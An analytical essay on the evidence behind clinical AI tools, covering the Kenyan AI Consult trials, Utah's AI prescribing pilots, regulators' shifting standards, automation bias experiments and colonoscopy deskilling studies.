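*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a first study done with OpenAI, found that clinicians who had the AI Consult tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The researchers calculated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. These figures rest on judgements about the quality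 of decisions, and OpenAI supplied the model.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure, from what had happened to each patient since the visit. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not.

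After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, so the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it. At another, 401 saw an officer without AI and 1,088 saw one with it. For example, a tool might lower failures from 3% to 2.5% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at a second clinic. If 800 of the 1,000 patients with AI attend the first clinic, but only 500 of the 1,000 without it do, there will be about 22 failures with AI and 20 without, even though the tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics.

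The 23% reduction is uncertain. The data were compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit. It was also too small to confirm a 23% reduction in the odds of failure. With failures at 2%, a trial would need roughly 13,500 patients in each group, compared with about 4,700 in this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, and more to allow for patients who share a clinician.

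Better decisions had less effect on patients than readers might expect from the first study. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts again preferred the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI. But 98% of patients avoided treatment failure whether or not their clinician had AI, which left little to improve. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly change.

Clinicians also set aside much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28% of cases. As in the NOHARM study, much of the advice's potential benefit did not carry over into clinicians' decisions.

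Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits AI Consult with prompting a referral that confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home", Njeri said. A 14-day trial might record no benefit for such a child, because the illness could take months to become obvious. For the same reason, it might miss the harm from a diagnosis that the tool delayed.

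Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the assistance was safe. They attributed no serious injuries to it, and 14 patients with AI assistance died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 without it. Because there were so few events, the statistical range for the odds of death or hospital admission with AI was wide, from 70% lower to 94% higher. The trial gives good reason to think that AI Consult was not causing frequent, obvious harm in these clinics, but it provides little evidence about rare harm.

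### The trials still missing

Evidence from live care is therefore strongest for a narrow image reader and weakest for the products that have spread fastest:

| Kind of tool | Closest evidence from use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram readers | MASAI, a large randomised trial | Deaths, and results in other countries |
| Sepsis alarms | Accuracy on live data, from Wong and colleagues | Deaths and needless treatment |
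| Language models that advise clinicians | A randomised trial in Kenya, by Agweyu and colleagues | A clear benefit, rare harms, and sicker patients |
| Chatbots for the public | Volunteers with imagined illnesses, from Bean and colleagues | Almost everything about real patients |
| Note-taking software | Time saved on documentation | Harm from errors in the record |

Good test results have predicted safe care best where the software does the same job in patient care as in testing. That is a reason to trust other image readers somewhat more than chatbots before their trials finish, but it doesn't guarantee they will be safe. The first Epic model also took its data from the record without relying on a user, and it still did badly in other hospitals.

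A decisive trial of sepsis alarms is feasible. The organisations still using Epic's first version could move to the second in random order, and researchers could compare the death rates of septic patients at organisations that had and had not yet switched. About 10% of septic patients at the four sites died in hospital. Detecting a fall to 9% would take about 13,500 septic patients in each group, and several times that to allow for differences between hospitals. The four sites recorded cases at a rate of nearly 19,000 a year, so a hundred organisations could probably finish the trial within a year. This trial would compare the new alarm only with the old one. To learn whether either is better than no alarm, some hospitals would have to switch theirs off.

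Studying sicker patients would help in trials of language models that advise clinicians. If 10% of patients without AI had treatment failures instead of 2%, a trial could detect the same 23% reduction in odds with about 2,800 patients in each group, before adjusting for patients who share a clinician. A hospital ward would therefore be a more informative setting than a clinic where most people recover anyway. The trial would also have to include a current model and record which advice clinicians ignored.

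Chatbots for the public are harder to study, because researchers cannot stop a control group from using them. A health insurer or telephone advice line could offer one to a randomly chosen half of its callers, then count deaths, needless emergency visits and people who arrived late for treatment of a serious illness. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive answers that doctors have scripted. That would be a fairer test of the software, though it would not reproduce the confusion of the people in Bean and colleagues' study.

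Evidence that a tool benefits patients would not show that it causes no rare harm. Even if the tool made no difference to deaths or hospital admissions, a trial would need roughly 460 such events to rule out a rise of more than about 20% in their odds. The Kenyan trial had 31. Recording 460 in clinics like Penda's would mean following nearly 140,000 patients, and researchers would have to repeat at least part of the work when the company replaces the model.

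## Does each approval lower the standard for the next?

Regulators and hospitals keep approving medical AI without most of these trials. The second step in the argument for catastrophe is that each approval makes the next one easier to get, so products will be approved on less and less evidence.

### How the standard slipped before Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. When engineers found in 1981 that gas had eroded one, they calculated that it would have sealed even with deeper erosion, and accepted the risk. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each time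 the engineers expanded what they considered normal.

Vaughan found that the standard could fall without anyone breaking the rules. Engineers recorded the damage, followed NASA's procedures and had a technical reason for each decision. The evening before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. But they had accepted so much damage on earlier flights that they could not prove this launch was different, and their managers withdrew the advice.

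Past success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would be 38%.

The ethicist John Banja applied the idea to hospitals in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (2010). Staff silence alarms or skip checks, often because they think a rule is inefficient or that breaking it helps the patient. Usually no one is harmed, and new colleagues learn the shortcut as normal practice.

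Normalisation in medical AI would mean that a regulator asks for less proof without new evidence of safety, mainly because it approved similar products before and saw nothing go wrong. A rising number of approvals is not enough to show this, because a regulator can reasonably ask for less proof after good trials, or for a product whose mistakes do little damage. Open deregulation also lowers standards, but voters and experts can see it happening and object.

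### Utah's first prescribing pilot

Utah is a good case to examine because the state has published its contracts, letters and some results. In January 2026 it became the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as asthma and high blood pressure. It may not renew controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

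Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company during a limited test. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets the terms for Doctronic. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

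Human review loosens in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach before the next phase. One measure is the share of requests the software approves, which could rise just because the software had become less strict. The Office can end the agreement at any time, but without a required figure, outsiders can't tell in advance what would count as failure.

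The second phase is also too small to rule out rare injuries. If the software's mistakes seriously injured one patient in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such injuries among the 1,000 patients in that phase. At that rate, it would seriously injure about 1,000 people if a million used it. Doctors' reviews could still reveal bad decisions before anyone was harmed, provided the reviewers had enough information to recognise them.

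### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, whose members are doctors and physician assistants, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

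The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor still approved every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the Board's role was advisory. It also invited the Board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. This was a good answer for the first phase, when a doctor's approval still protected patients. The state promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, and that a doctor would then review each renewal soon after the software issued it, though a patient might already have collected the medicine by that time.

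Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed stricter terms in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, from the drugs the software could renew. The software would also have to ask patients about bleeding before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and patients on one diuretic would need a recent blood test. The Office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause denying any liability for malpractice and to stop applying its damages cap to renewal decisions. The cap was $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater.

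These proposals raised the standard, and several were responses to public criticism by members of the medical and pharmacy boards. They also suggest that the review before launch missed some risks. The same memorandum states that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on the list.

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose a weaker safeguard for medical records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video visit. The prescription database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing or a hospital has told them to stop taking one. The Office accepted that this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. But a firm requirement would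 exclude many people without a regular doctor, and pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions without full records.

Comparing the software with ordinary care is fair, but it can lower the standard, because the shortcuts that busy clinics already take become the benchmark for a system that might take them far more often.

### The five-month results

Doctronic's software approved 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those approvals, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

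| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| Pass to a doctor | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) | 280 |

A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, leaving about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither accepted. The second doctor apparently saw no others besides those the first had questioned, so this step could only raise the agreement rate.

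The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal by the information the software had collected. If its questions didn't cover dizziness, the reviewer might not know that a patient was dizzy and might agree with a bad renewal. The results do not include patients' health outcomes.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its software and the doctors disagreed, and it rated none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate". But a doctor was approving every prescription, so these results are weak evidence of how safe the software would be working alone. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that someone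 could exploit deliberately, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

In a June letter to the Board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use on its own. Before renewals go out without a doctor's prior approval, the College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence of whether the software misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or serves some groups of patients worse.

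How Doctronic handles its overcautious referrals could be an early sign of slipping standards. The Office said it was in no hurry to reduce them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doctors' opinions of those referrals are some evidence in favor of retuning, but the 91% figure would not apply to the retuned software. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in TechTarget, describes a related danger called "scope creep", in which a vendor can substantially change an AI system after an institution has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

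By August, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase and the Office had begun an independent review, so the rollout does not seem rushed. But Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, while the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The difference may be a reporting error. If the state has accepted the 10% check, though, it has lowered the standard before anyone has published the independent review.

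### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah's second prescribing agreement was with Legion, whose software renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. In October 2026 a third company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its three stages, which resemble Doctronic's but involve fewer patients:

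| Company | Task | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 drugs | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | Monthly sample |
| Legion | Renewing psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | New prescriptions for acne | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample |

Supporters of the programme can point out that several safeguards became stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's decisions in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, whereas Doctronic has no numerical pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service and has the state review those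 terms before launch. Nolla also worked with the Medical Board before starting. On this reading, Utah learned from the criticism of Doctronic's pilot.

Nolla's task is also fairly safe. Its software treats only adults without severe acne, offers no oral drugs and chooses from treatments that people approved beforehand. An error would usually mean irritated skin or a useless cream, although an app could also mistake a more serious condition for acne.

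A critic can reply that the permission widened faster than the evidence grew. In April, the state reassured the Medical Board that Doctronic's software could not start new prescriptions. Six months later, the state let another company's software do so, when the only published results came from renewals that doctors had checked in advance. The only public evidence of Nolla's accuracy is the company's own report that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Doctronic's 91% and Nolla's 96% would both miss Legion's first pass mark, though the three measures may not be comparable.

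Utah also approved an app that will authorise routine refills and another that will design pelvic floor therapy. All three of the new pilots could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). The state has signed further contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

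So far, Utah's record looks somewhat more like a staged test than normalisation of deviance, because the state added safeguards as it went and chose a low-risk use for the new power. The record would look much worse if Utah used the acne pilot's success to justify letting AI start patients on blood thinners.

Utah is now drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft dated 24 November, which separates software that assists a clinician from two kinds that can act before or without a clinician's review. The draft counts review as meaningful only if a licensed professional evaluates the specific result for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's second phase would not meet that definition. A company running such a system would be responsible for it as a health care provider is,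 without protection from malpractice claims. Utah published the draft before any prescribing pilot had reported how its software performs without a doctor's prior approval.

### Where the federal standard has moved

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah.

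The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support is a clearer case of a falling standard. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a medical device. The FDA now chooses not to enforce its device requirements for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, a policy called enforcement discretion. Little evidence about patients' health supported the change.

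The standard fell without new evidence of safety, which meets half of the test for normalisation. But unlike the engineers in Vaughan's account, the FDA lowered it openly and by choice. A later administration could reverse the guidance, though this would become harder once thousands of clinics relied on the tools.

Clearance by similarity comes closer to gradual drift, because the earlier device a maker cites may have reached the market by the same route. Small differences between successive devices can add up to a large difference between the first and the last. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced this process in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013). The artificial hip they studied descended from 95 earlier devices over more than five decades and reached patients without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer recalled it in 2010 after an unusually large number of patients needed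 another operation.

AI devices can also be traced back through earlier clearances. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger found in a 2023 study in The Lancet Digital Health that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they examined had an immediate predecessor that didn't use AI. Those devices aren't necessarily unsafe, because the FDA can ask for performance data at every step, but a long line of clearances may contain no trial of whether patients benefit.

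The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI could raise the standard. It proposes stricter testing and monitoring than many language-model tools now face. But the paper is not binding, and the January guidance keeps many of these tools outside the category that the agency reviews.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union tightened its device law in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must now be assessed by an independent body before sale. The AI Act of 2024 added rules for high-risk systems, including medical ones, on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Lawmakers originally planned to apply these rules to medical devices from August 2027.

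In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to as late as August 2028 because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. A month later, it proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies the duties directly, so that device law would govern them instead. The Commission cited cost and overlapping rules to justify the proposals, and did not claim that medical AI had proved safer than lawmakers expected. Device law would still require outside assessment of most medical AI software, including some advice tools that the United States exempts.

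British device law still follows older European rules, which let companies certify much low-risk software themselves. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, plans to put more software in higher-risk classes. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work out how to test AI products, but taking part does not mean a product is approved. In September 2025, the agency launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

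Britain has tightened some rules, while the EU is considering whether to loosen rules it adopted after a scandal, so standards in Europe and Britain have not declined steadily.

### Does laxity spread beyond medicine?

Medicine has a reputation for demanding proof, so a company in another field could argue that software trusted to prescribe drugs is good enough to draft a will or assess a loan. If regulators accepted that argument, a medical approval based on weak evidence would lower standards in other fields, and people might get used to checking AI less in general.

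Utah lawmakers created the programme in 2024 for companies in any industry, and it later allowed the prescribing pilots. Medicine was therefore not the reason other fields were included, although a popular medical pilot could help the programme continue.

The spread of these programmes from state to state is easier to see. Arizona and Texas had similar programmes by January 2026, Wyoming was preparing one, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. But advances in AI have led some other states to pass laws that reserve professional licences for humans, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles. There is little evidence that lax standards in medicine cause lax standards elsewhere.

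### When a scandal tightens the rules

The history of drug regulation is the best argument against an endless decline in approval standards. Before 1962, an American company had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and its application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more data on thalidomide, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Its maker still gave it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental product.

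After the birth defects caused by thalidomide became public, Congress required well-controlled studies showing that a drug works, including for drugs already approved. The FDA and its advisers reviewed about 3,400 drugs approved since 1938 and found roughly 1,050 ineffective. Decades of weak approvals had not permanently lowered the standard, although the review took more than twenty years.

The correction came only after thalidomide had harmed thousands of children, so even a working cycle of scandal and reform can allow large-scale harm. It also depended on doctors recognising the cause, which took about four years from the drug's launch in West Germany even though the limb defects were rare and conspicuous. If a sepsis alarm missed patients, doctors would have no such distinctive sign to point them to the cause.

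Some scandals lead to little change in regulation. After failures of metal-on-metal hip implants, the FDA began requiring full premarket approval for them in 2016. But it kept clearing most other devices based on their similarity to existing ones, even though an Institute of Medicine committee had recommended in 2011 that it replace that system. A disaster with one AI product might likewise lead to strict rules for that product without changing the process that allowed it onto the market.

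### Evidence that would decide between the two readings

Researchers could measure whether standards fall by using the summaries the FDA publishes of the devices it clears. For each AI device, they would record how much harm a mistake could cause, what evidence the maker supplied and which earlier device it cited. If normalisation is occurring, later devices should be cleared on smaller or weaker studies than earlier ones that did the same task and had the same potential for harm. If the studies stay as strong or improve, the second link in the argument fails for these devices. For tools outside the FDA's review, researchers would need hospitals' purchasing records to compare what a hospital required before buying its first language-model adviser with what it required before buying its third.

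Utah could provide an answer sooner. Critics would have more support if the state moved Doctronic to the second phase with an agreement rate near 91% without explaining why Legion needs 98%. The programme's defenders would have more support if it first published a pass mark, then kept Doctronic in the first phase until independent reviewers confirmed the results. The state could also randomly assign willing patients to renew prescriptions through the software or in the usual way, then count missed doses, hospital admissions and dangerous drug combinations in both groups.

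Whether any pilot fails will also matter. If Utah runs twenty pilots and all of them move through their phases on schedule, either the state chose its companies very well or the phases are too easy to pass.

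## Can clinicians catch the machine's mistakes?

Utah's prescribing pilots begin with a doctor approving every decision, and the FDA exempts some decision-support software only if a professional can review the basis for its advice. Toro-Tobon reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. A regulator that expects clinicians to catch the software's mistakes can accept weaker evidence about the software itself. The third step in the argument for catastrophe is that clinicians get worse at catching those mistakes as they get used to the tools.

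### What it takes to catch an error

Suppose software marks a head scan as normal when it shows a small bleed near the edge of the brain. To catch the error, the radiologist has to notice the bleed, doubt the software's verdict, check it against an older scan or with a colleague, and then overrule the software. If the radiologist fails at any step, the error gets through. A radiologist who succeeds at each step 88% of the time catches 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 60%, of errors. At 67% per step, the radiologist catches 20%.

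Mistakes are hardest to notice when the software is usually right, because clinicians may become less vigilant, as AHRQ warns. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors working with AI, Sánchez (2026) suggests that a language model's fluent prose can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. Doctors may also examine an answer less closely if it agrees with what they already suspected.

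How much work it takes to check an AI tool's output depends on the tool. If software marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can look at it in seconds. Sánchez points out that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis without the chatbot. If a doctor receives 30 such diagnoses a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes an hour and a half.

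Overruling the software can also feel legally risky. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about an imagined tool that recommends drug doses. The physicians worried that they or their colleagues would default to its decision in a busy hospital. Mansi and Riedl add that fear of liability can also lead doctors to ignore the software even when it is right, if they expect to be blamed whatever they do.

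### When weaker checking still gives better results

Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 cases and the software is wrong in 10 of them. The clinician catches 60% of the errors, so 4 get through. A better version of the software makes only 2 errors, but the clinician now rarely sees one and catches only 20%, so on average 1.6 get through. Patients are safer even though the clinician catches a much smaller share of the errors.

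| Situation | Software errors per 1,000 cases | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Software half as error-prone | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| Much better software | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Much better software, after a faulty update | 10 | 20% | 8 |

A study showing that doctors catch fewer mistakes therefore doesn't prove that patients are worse off. In this example, halving the software's errors would be enough to make up for the weaker checking.

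Trading vigilance for better software harms patients if the software later gets worse. In the last row, a faulty update brings back the original 10 errors, but the reader is still less vigilant, so twice as many errors get through as at the start. The trade can also harm patients if the remaining errors are more dangerous. If one in ten of the 4 errors that originally got through was fatal, but half of the later 1.6 are, deaths double from 0.4 to 0.8 per 1,000 cases. And if the software is unavailable, patients depend entirely on what the reader can still do alone.

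### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

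| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. These percentages don't measure how much the bad suggestions lowered accuracy, because the study compared them with good suggestions, which may have raised scores, rather than with unaided reading. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

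A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did compare aided with unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Radiologists may be reassured when the software marks nothing, which is worrying because nothing on the screen prompts them to look again.

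Doctors may be no more easily misled by a machine than by a person. In another experiment in the review, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. It lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. But software, unlike a human expert, can advise on every scan in a hospital, so doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice can do more damage when the advice comes from software.

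Language models mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors.

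Physicians given only sound advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed advice. This gap understates the effect of flawed advice, because the second group received it on only three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 29 percentage points. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question such models. Flawed advice still lowered their accuracy, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

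Attempts to help people reject bad advice have had mixed results. One idea is for the software to explain its answer so that the doctor can spot faulty reasoning. Sketchy, a company that sells medical study tools, cites a 2026 randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations cut medical students' diagnostic accuracy nearly in half, while correct explanations did not measurably improve it. Sánchez warns that software often produces an explanation after reaching its answer, and that the explanation may not reflect how it got there. Such an explanation can increase a doctor's trust without making errors easier to see.

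General warnings to distrust AI could also backfire, because doctors already reject a lot of good advice, as those in the NOHARM study did. In an earlier randomised trial, 50 American doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and says this is strongest among highly trained experts. The same doctor can follow wrong advice and dismiss right advice, so more suspicion would reduce the first mistake but increase the second, unless something helps the doctor tell right advice from wrong.

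### Colonoscopy without the software

Automation bias affects doctors' decisions while the software is running, but deskilling would also affect them when it is off. The main evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

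Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for marking growths in late 2021. The centres then used it only on some days, as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction, while doctors were getting used to it. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

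The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. An earlier laboratory study had found that endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking growths.

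The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths with or without the new software. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change in habits was more likely.

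In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Inspection time strongly affects what doctors find, and a record of it would have helped test the workload explanation.

Two details in the results also call for caution. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% recorded before it was introduced. Chance could explain that difference. If it doesn't, either the doctors' attention had dropped by more than the software could make up for, or something else was lowering detection with or without AI. The five female endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, also account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average on their own, and the researchers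 accept that this may explain part of the result.

The missed growths were probably not the most dangerous ones. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, about as often in both periods. They found six cancers before the software was introduced and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

Later studies have not confirmed the Polish result. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed software in half its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. However, doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

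The best test so far is Norwegian. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
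|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using the software than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Dependence on the software might therefore fade once doctors stop using it.

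The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian measure leaves out growths smaller than five millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small ones. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The studies make it plausible that doctors look less carefully on days when software they normally use is off, but provide no good evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

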